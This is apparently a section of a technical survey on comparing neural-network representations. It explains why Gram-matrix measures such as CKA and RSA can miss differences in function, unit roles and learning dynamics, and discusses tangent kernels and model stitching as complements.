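Harder tasks put more constraints on the information in a network's representation, but even the most demanding task, reconstructing the input, does not fix the inner products. Almudévar and Ortega prove that if two representations contain the same information about a detailed label, such as a dog's breed, they also contain the same information about any coarser one, such as whether the animal is a dog. The ring autoencoders reconstruct their inputs perfectly, so their representations contain the same information about the input, but their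 Gram matrices differ.

Yamins and Nayebi make a stronger claim about individual units in *Contravariance Theory*. The name comes from a principle Cao and Yamins proposed in 2024, that harder tasks have less varied solutions. The theory uses two notions of alignment between corresponding layers. In weak alignment, an affine map takes one network's pre-activations to the other's, keeping distinct ones distinct. In strong alignment, the units also match one for one, up to rescaling.

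A ReLU unit counts as used if the task's inputs fall on both sides of its threshold and its activation affects the next layer. The hardness of a task for a given layer is the smallest number m of used units that a network of that design needs to solve the task to a chosen accuracy.

By the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has a match in the other network. At least a fraction m/d of the units in a layer of d units must therefore match. The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU's graph. The next layer's response changes slope where a used unit switches on, and the map between the networks cannot remove that change, so the kinks must occur at the same inputs in both networks. This argument doesn't apply to the ring autoencoders, because the kinks of opposite units cancel in the output.

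The second theorem works backwards from the last layer. Suppose two networks are weakly aligned there and every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit duplicates or cancels what others do. Then the units of each earlier layer also match, except for a set of weights with probability zero under any smooth distribution. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". Another version allows small errors, but its guarantee weakens with every layer. For example, if each of five layers can double an error, the bound on the share of mismatched units grows by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024.

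In transformers, the conclusion about matching units holds for the blocks of ordinary units between attention layers. It does not extend to the axes of the residual stream, although weak alignment can still pass along the stream.

### Aligned units with a CKA near zero

*Contravariance Theory* proves that even networks with matching units can have dissimilar Gram matrices. For example, two units might have centred activations on the probe set that are perpendicular and of equal length. Network A contains M copies of the first unit and one of the second, while network B contains one of the first and M of the second. Each network divides a unit's outgoing weights among its copies, so both compute the same function. An invertible linear map also takes either layer's activations to the other's.

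Let q₁ and q₂ be the centred Gram matrices of the two units alone, scaled to length 1. They are perpendicular when treated as vectors. The networks' centred Gram matrices are then proportional to Mq₁ + q₂ and q₁ + Mq₂, and their cosine is

CKA = 2M/(M² + 1).

| Copies M | CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.02 |

Yamins and Nayebi propose two ways to remove this ambiguity before comparing networks. One counts each distinct essential unit once and scales its activations to length 1. The other balances a penalty for producing a feature against the size of the weights applied to it. After either correction, the two networks have a CKA of 1. However, both methods require each unit's activations, so a researcher who has kept only the Gram matrix K cannot apply them.

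### How minimal are real networks?

The theory's relevance depends on the ratio m/d, which nobody has measured well for large networks. Yamins and Nayebi expect it to be moderate or high, because a layer has far fewer units than the network has weights. A common vision transformer, for instance, handles a very broad task with layers of 768 and 3,072 units. They also note that larger language models keep improving with more data and computation, which suggests that the added units are useful. They accept that only experiments, such as removing units or retraining narrower layers, could settle the question.

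There is some evidence that the ratio is low in particular layers. In the most accurate CIFAR-10 classifier that Canatar and Pehlevan studied, training reduced the rank of a late layer's Gram matrix from 256 to about 10. If the rank is 10, all the other units are linear combinations of ten units on the tested inputs. A readout could therefore use only those ten, and the theorem would guarantee matches for at most about 4% of the layer.

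Direct comparisons of units also give the theory little support. Most neurons in the GPT-2 model described earlier had no close counterpart in copies with other random seeds. The theory predicts that neurons in this part of the transformer will match, so the models probably don't meet its conditions closely. In image networks trained from different seeds, pre-activations correspond almost linearly at each layer, which is consistent with the theory, but the correspondence is much worse after the nonlinear function. If most units matched one for one up to a positive scale, their activations would still correspond after a ReLU, so this pattern also suggests that many units do not match.

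Theiss and colleagues object that researchers usually use larger networks for harder tasks, so a harder task need not reduce the number of solutions. The spare units add solutions as fast as the task rules them out. This is a strong objection to the claim that difficulty alone explains why networks resemble one another, but difficulty combined with a preference for small weights could still explain it.

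Independently trained networks may also have similar Gram matrices for a reason unrelated to minimality. Very wide networks in the lazy regime start with nearly identical Gram matrices, and training barely changes them, so the matrices would be just as similar if the networks had learned different tasks.

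## Same Gram matrix, different functions and different neurons

A Gram matrix can stay the same while every answer a network gives changes, even if we compute the matrix at the output layer. Suppose a classifier has three outputs, for cats, dogs and lorries, and responds to each photograph with a 1 at the correct output and 0 at the other two. We then move each row of its output weights down one place, and the last row to the top:

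| Photograph | Original output | New output | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | Dog |
| Dog | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | Lorry |
| Lorry | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | Cat |

Accuracy falls from 100% to zero, but two photographs still have an inner product of 1 if they belong to the same class and 0 otherwise, so K is unchanged. Comparing the two classifiers therefore gives perfect RSA and CKA scores. Their hidden layers are also identical, so even Gram matrices from every layer would not distinguish them.

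The output Gram matrix shows which photographs get the same answer, but not what the answer is. Six assignments of the three names fit this K, and with ten classes there would be more than 3.6 million. Knowing a few outputs removes the ambiguity if they span the output space, because K gives the inner product of every other output with each of them, which is enough to calculate it. In this example, the outputs for one photograph from each class are enough. The ambiguity is smallest for a network with a single output. If the column vector f contains its output for each photograph, then K = ffᵀ, which determines f except for its sign.

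A hidden layer's Gram matrix determines much less about the network because it omits the output weights. Someone can retrain those weights for a new task without changing the matrix.

### Identical activations, perpendicular updates

Hidden Gram matrices do not always predict how a network will learn. In *The Geometry of Updates*, Sweeney (2026) proves that even when two tasks produce the same activations, training on them can change the output weights in completely different ways.

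Let a be the feature vector that enters the output weights for one training example, and let e be the error, with one entry per output (the predicted probability minus the target). The gradient for the weight from unit j to output k is aⱼeₖ. For two examples, the inner product of the gradients is therefore

(a·a′)(e·e′).

Activations supply only the first factor. If the errors are perpendicular, so are the gradients, even when a and a′ are identical.

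Sweeney's construction uses tasks with the same inputs but separate outputs. For example, one task might be to classify an animal as a cat or a dog, using outputs 1 and 2, and another to classify it as young or old, using outputs 3 and 4. In each task, the network assigns probabilities only to that task's two outputs. If it starts by giving each a probability of ½, a young cat produces the error (−½, ½, 0, 0) in the first task and (0, 0, −½, ½) in the second. The inner product of these errors is zero, although both tasks have the same K.

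To compare whole tasks, Sweeney uses the Fisher matrix, the average of ggᵀ over a task's examples, where g is the gradient written as a column. The numerator of the cosine between two tasks' Fisher matrices is the average of (a·a′)²(e·e′)². The cosine is 0 for the two animal tasks, and 1 for either task compared with itself. A measure that uses only activations must give the same score in both cases, so no formula can convert a CKA score into this cosine. But the squares remove sign information from the cosine. If we swapped the labels "cat" and "dog", every error in the example would change sign and the updates would be opposite, but the cosine would still be 1.

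Sweeney also tested the idea on the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts ended in "The answer is", and only the pair of words that stood for the two answers varied, for instance Yes/No, True/False or the reversed No/Yes. The model's activations at that point depend only on the prompt, so they were the same for every pair. Sweeney then fine-tuned the model on one pair and measured how much this helped with another. For each target pair, a selection method had to pick the most helpful of five others:

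| Selection method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Activations only | 20% |
| Activations and errors together | 66.7% |
| Errors only | 72.2% |

The design guarantees the 20%, which is the rate for guessing, because identical activations give no basis for ranking. The experiment showed that fine-tuning on different pairs had very different effects and that the errors predicted these effects well. The gap between the last two methods is three choices out of 54.

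Activations were much more useful when the inputs differed. In a test on 100 domains of text, with 24 candidate sources for each, activations alone picked the best source 46.3% of the time and the joint measure 45.7%, compared with 4.2% for guessing. The theorem covers only the final layer's weights and tasks that share a set of outputs. Sweeney does not claim that CKA is uninformative in general. Among fine-tuned vision transformers, CKA's correlation with the cosine between Fisher matrices was 0.43.

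### Properties that coincide in the probe set

Two layers that respond to different properties have the same Gram matrix if those properties always occur together in the probe set. Suppose one layer outputs 1 for red pictures and −1 for blue ones, while another outputs 1 for squares and −1 for circles. On a probe set of red squares and blue circles, the two layers give the same output for every picture. Adding more pictures of these two kinds would not distinguish the layers, but adding one red circle would. If the probe set includes all four combinations of color and shape in equal numbers, the CKA falls from 1 to 0.

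In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call the false match a "mimic effect" and the dependence on the probe set a "modulation effect". Their simplest case compares two kernels for points in a plane. The cosine kernel depends only on the points' directions from the origin, and the Gaussian kernel only on the distance between them. With one cluster of points around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1), both Gram matrices have the same two blocks. If the clusters move to (1, 1) and (8, 8), the distance between them stays the same, so the Gaussian kernel still separates them. But their centres now lie in the same direction from the origin, so the blocks largely disappear from the cosine matrix.

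The effect also appeared in image classifiers. Dujmović and colleagues trained one network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and others on copies in which the position of a single added pixel indicated the category. The first network ignored the pixel, but the others relied on it entirely, classifying marked images perfectly and unmarked ones at close to chance.

The researchers chose the ten pixel positions in advance. In one version, the distances between positions closely followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On marked images, the RSA score between the pixel-reading network and the ordinary network was about as high in this version as the score between two ordinarily trained networks. The score was much lower when the positions had no such pattern, and on unmarked images it was low in every version. The test used 50 images that the researchers selected as typical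 of their categories, so a random sample might have given a less clear result.

They obtained the same result with brain recordings. Using 3,200 pictures that experimenters had shown to macaques, they trained networks to rely on a small white patch. When the patch positions followed the distances between categories in the macaques' visual area IT, these networks matched IT as closely as networks that had learned from the pictures themselves did.

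All these pixel positions copied distances that the researchers had already measured, which natural images are unlikely to do by accident. So in a fourth study, Dujmović and colleagues arranged the pixels by a hierarchy of categories. Pixels for living things were close together and far from those for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. The pixel-reading networks matched human IT as well as ordinary networks did, and random positions gave a significantly lower score. This result is more worrying than the earlier ones because many real properties follow the same hierarchy. Dogs and cats, for example, resemble each other in colour, texture and shape more than either resembles an aeroplane.

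The experiments show that two systems can have a high RSA score even when they rely on different properties. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments cannot establish that any published match between networks and brains arose this way. They recommend testing on more varied datasets and running controlled experiments that change one property at a time.

One reply is that a representation is its pattern of similarities, so two systems with the same pattern represent the inputs alike by definition. Dujmović and colleagues answer that the pattern changes with the probe set, and that scientists usually want to know which property a system uses. Lampinen and colleagues raise the related concern that two people's brains might align on only some features. In language comprehension, for example, people's brains share a few dimensions, but these don't account for most of the explainable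 variance within each person.

### Which units carry which property

The same Gram matrix can also come from layers whose units do different jobs. Take a layer with one unit for colour (1 for red, −1 for blue) and one for shape (1 for squares, −1 for circles), and rotate its axes by 45 degrees:

| Picture | Colour and shape units | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
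| Red circle | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Blue square | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Blue circle | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

Like any rotation, this one leaves K unchanged. But the first unit now outputs 0 for both a red square and a blue circle, and the second outputs 0 for both a red circle and a blue square. Neither unit alone determines the colour or the shape, so a readout for either property needs both units.

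The rotation changes the result of ablation, a common experiment in which a researcher sets a unit to zero and observes what the network can no longer do. Setting the first unit to zero in the original layer removes colour, so red and blue squares get the same feature vector. In the rotated layer, it gives the red circle and the blue square the same vector and leaves the other two pictures distinct. Both layers had the same K before the ablation, so a researcher could not have used K to predict which pictures would end up with the same vector.

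K can also be the same for a sparse code, in which each input activates only a few units, and a dense one. *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks* (van Meegen and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes two extreme classifiers for two classes. In one, each class activates a single unit of its own, and in the other, each class activates its own half of the units. With 100 units, one activation of 7.07 and fifty activations of 1 both give a squared length of 50, so the Gram matrices are equal. Removing an active unit erases a class in the first network but reduces the class's squared length by 2% in the second.

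Often no choice of axes would give every property its own unit. A layer can represent more properties than it has units by using directions that are not perpendicular, which researchers call superposition. For example, three properties in a two-unit layer might lie along directions 120 degrees apart. However we rotate the axes, at least one of these directions must involve both units, and at least one unit must respond to several properties. K would still contain the inner product of any two of the directions (−½ if they have length 1), but not how the directions lie relative to the units.

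Some kinds of sparseness survive rotation. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of directions and reconstructs the activations for each input from only a few of them. Rotating the activations and the directions together changes neither the reconstruction error nor the strength of each direction on each input. In principle, a researcher could therefore fit a sparse autoencoder to coordinates rebuilt from K and recover the same strengths. But to change the network's activations along one of the directions, the researcher would need to know how the rebuilt coordinates relate to the real units.

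### Codes in trained classifiers

The lost axes probably matter, because training is unlikely to spread properties over the units at random. ReLUs and similar functions act on each unit separately, which distinguishes the unit axes from other directions. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) calls directions that a network's operations single out in this way a "privileged basis", and provides a test of whether activations cluster around them after training.

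van Meegen and Sompolinsky worked out the arrangement mathematically for wide classifiers in the feature-learning regime. They considered networks drawn from a Bayesian posterior by long, noisy training with weight decay. The form of the code depended on the units' nonlinear function:

| Units | Resulting code |
|---|---|
| Linear | Every unit responds to all classes, with varying strength |
| Sigmoidal (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) | Large groups of units share the same response to the classes |
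| ReLU | A few very active units respond to one class each |

In a simulation with three classes and 500 ReLU units, three units carried the information about the classes, and the activations of the other 497 were largely independent of class. A sigmoidal network of the same width had four groups of units: three that each responded to a different pair of classes, and a small fourth group that responded to all three classes. Changing the target output for incorrect classes from 0.1 to 0.5 changed which groups appeared. In a simpler task with two classes, the Gram matrices of all three kinds of network looked alike, with blocks corresponding to the classes, although the activations looked completely different.

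These codes are more specific than neural collapse, the state in which every training image of a class has the same feature vector. Any rotation of a collapsed layer is still collapsed, because the definition involves only lengths and angles. Only renumbering the units preserves the codes, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky note that a rotation would hide them.

The codes also appeared in networks trained on MNIST digits, for training images and new ones. Sigmoidal networks trained on 100 images from three CIFAR-10 classes had a clear code for the training images but not for new ones. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky believe that such codes had gone unnoticed because they require a weight penalty that depends on dataset size, which is uncommon in practice. So ordinary classifiers may not have such clean codes.

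### Unit axes in independently trained networks

Khosla, Williams and colleagues compared units in vision and hearing networks and in recordings from sensory areas of the brain. They found that the units of different systems matched one another better than randomly rotated axes did, which suggests that unit axes are not arbitrary. *Contravariance Theory* cites this work as evidence for its claim that hard tasks can force units to match.

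de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, applied the same method to 12 language models. They gave 627 sentences to two models and matched each unit of one to the most strongly correlated unit of the other, using part of the sentences. They then measured the correlation of the matched units on the remaining sentences and repeated the procedure after rotating one model's axes at random. Every rotated copy has the same Gram matrix as the original, so any drop in the correlation must come from information that K omits.

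They repeated the procedure with brain scans of people reading the same sentences, matching each small region of the scan to a single unit:

| What the units were matched to | Original axes | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Units of other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain scans, first 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain scans, other 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons between models, and for all 12 models in both sets of scans. For at least nine of the models, they also did better at matching properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant. But when the target was a model or a linguistic property, a rotation chosen to maximise the correlation did much better than the original axes. Most of what these models share therefore does not lie along individual units. In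 the vision networks and sensory areas that Khosla and colleagues studied, the original axes were much closer to the best rotation.

The preference for unit axes develops mainly during training. De Varda and colleagues compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds and the order of their training data. The average advantage of unit axes over random axes was 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000.

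The cause is unclear. The activations came from the residual stream, which has no unit-by-unit nonlinear function, so *Contravariance Theory* does not predict the effect. de Varda and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the Adam optimiser may be responsible, because it scales each weight's update separately. The tuning of ordinary units elsewhere in the network might then carry over to particular axes of the stream.

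They also trained ridge readouts for the linguistic properties and measured how evenly the weights were spread. In every model, the readouts relied on fewer units with the original axes than after a random rotation. They suggest this could reduce interference between properties but did not test that either.

### Adding the readout and the gradients

K and a list of readout weights are not enough to recover a network's outputs, because each weight applies to a particular unit, while K determines the feature vectors only up to a rotation. We also need the inner product of the readout with each feature vector, which is the output itself (apart from any added constant). We can record these inner products by appending the readout's weights to X as an extra row. The enlarged Gram matrix then contains the original K, the outputs for all the probes and the squared length of the readout, so it determines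 the function on the probe set but not on other inputs. Appending the unit axes as rows would also restore the individual activations, since the inner product of a feature vector with a unit's axis is that unit's activation.

Gradients add information about how the output would respond to changes in the weights. The tangent kernel is the table of inner products between these gradients. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) proposes using its leading eigenvectors to find the properties a trained network has learned. For a single weight matrix, the kernel is the Gram matrix of that matrix's input activations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the rest of the network.

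Lin first tested this on networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 29, so that 20 + 15 gives 6. Researchers already knew how such networks work. The first network, with one hidden layer, represents a and b with sine and cosine waves of 14 frequencies and combines them into waves in a + b. Its tangent kernel had two groups of large eigenvalues, with 56 in each. The eigenvectors of the first group covered the waves in a and in b almost completely, with an overlap of 27.5 out of a possible 28 for a. Those of the second group covered the waves in a + b and a − b, with an overlap of 26.5 for a + b. Random vectors had an overlap of about 1.8.

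Only the second group is evidence of learning. The first group was present before training, because the kernel includes the inner products of the raw inputs, and Lin's way of encoding the numbers already produces waves. The second group's overlap with waves in a + b grew during training, and grew fastest at about the time the network suddenly began to solve new examples, after it had already fitted its training examples.

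The second network, a one-layer transformer, learned waves of only two frequencies. The leading eigenvectors for its output weights had an overlap of 3.97 out of 4 with waves in a + b. But nothing comes after these weights, so their kernel for any one output is the Gram matrix of the last layer's feature vectors, as Lin's formulas show. An analyst with K alone would have found the same waves, because the gradients can make a difference only for earlier weights.

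A test on the language model Gemma 3 270M gives better evidence that they do. Lin used 1,024 short passages from simple children's stories and labelled each by grammatical properties of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. At each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the 25 leading eigenvectors of the tangent kernel for one weight matrix and the 25 leading principal components of the activations. For each property, Lin chose the best candidate of each kind on half of the passages and tested it on the other half. The score is the probability that a passage with the property ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5:

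| Property of the predicted word | Tangent kernel | Principal components |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Verb | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Pronoun | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Plural | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Third person | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The tangent kernel did better on 13 of the 14 properties, all except third person. The gradients may not be the reason, because the two methods also used different activations. The principal components came from the residual stream, and the tangent kernel came from the units that feed into it. The labels also described the model's own prediction, which may favour a kernel built from the output's gradients. Lin notes that the model and dataset were small, the stories were unusually simple, and the results are correlations. Nobody has yet changed the model's activations along these directions to see whether its predictions change.

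The tangent kernel is also a Gram matrix, with gradients in place of feature vectors, so we can't tell from it which units do what. The sum of the kernels for all the outputs also stays the same if we swap the labels "cat", "dog" and "lorry" among the outputs, because this only changes which output each gradient belongs to.

### Exchanging parts of networks

Another option is to intervene by feeding one network's representations into the other. Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trainable map, trains only that map, and measures how well the combined network performs. Unlike a comparison of Gram matrices, this test uses the second network's later weights.

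Stitching can still make networks that represent different properties look compatible if those properties coincide in the data. Suppose the early layers represent only colour and the later ones expect shape. If we train the map on red squares and blue circles, it can translate "red" into "square", and the stitched network will work perfectly on pictures of the same kinds. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) discusses a case of this kind, reported by Smith and colleagues in 2025, in which networks trained to use different visual cues appeared compatible.

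Their remedy is to train the map on inputs that look different but have almost the same representation in the first network. They start from random noise and adjust it until the early layers respond to it nearly as they do to a real image. For the colour network, such inputs would have the right colour but could have any shape. The later layers would respond to them inconsistently, so the map could no longer learn to translate "red" into "square".

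In tests on image classifiers, this method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had hidden. It also indicated that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of true similarity, so they judged the method partly by whether its results matched reasonable expectations. They stitched only ResNet-18 networks.

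Inputs like these are also useful probes for a Gram matrix. A red square and a red circle are at distance 0 in the colour layer and distance 2 in the shape layer, so including both would distinguish two layers that match perfectly on red squares and blue circles. Jones and colleagues took this approach in 2022 by computing CKA on inputs constructed to match a network's representations of real images.
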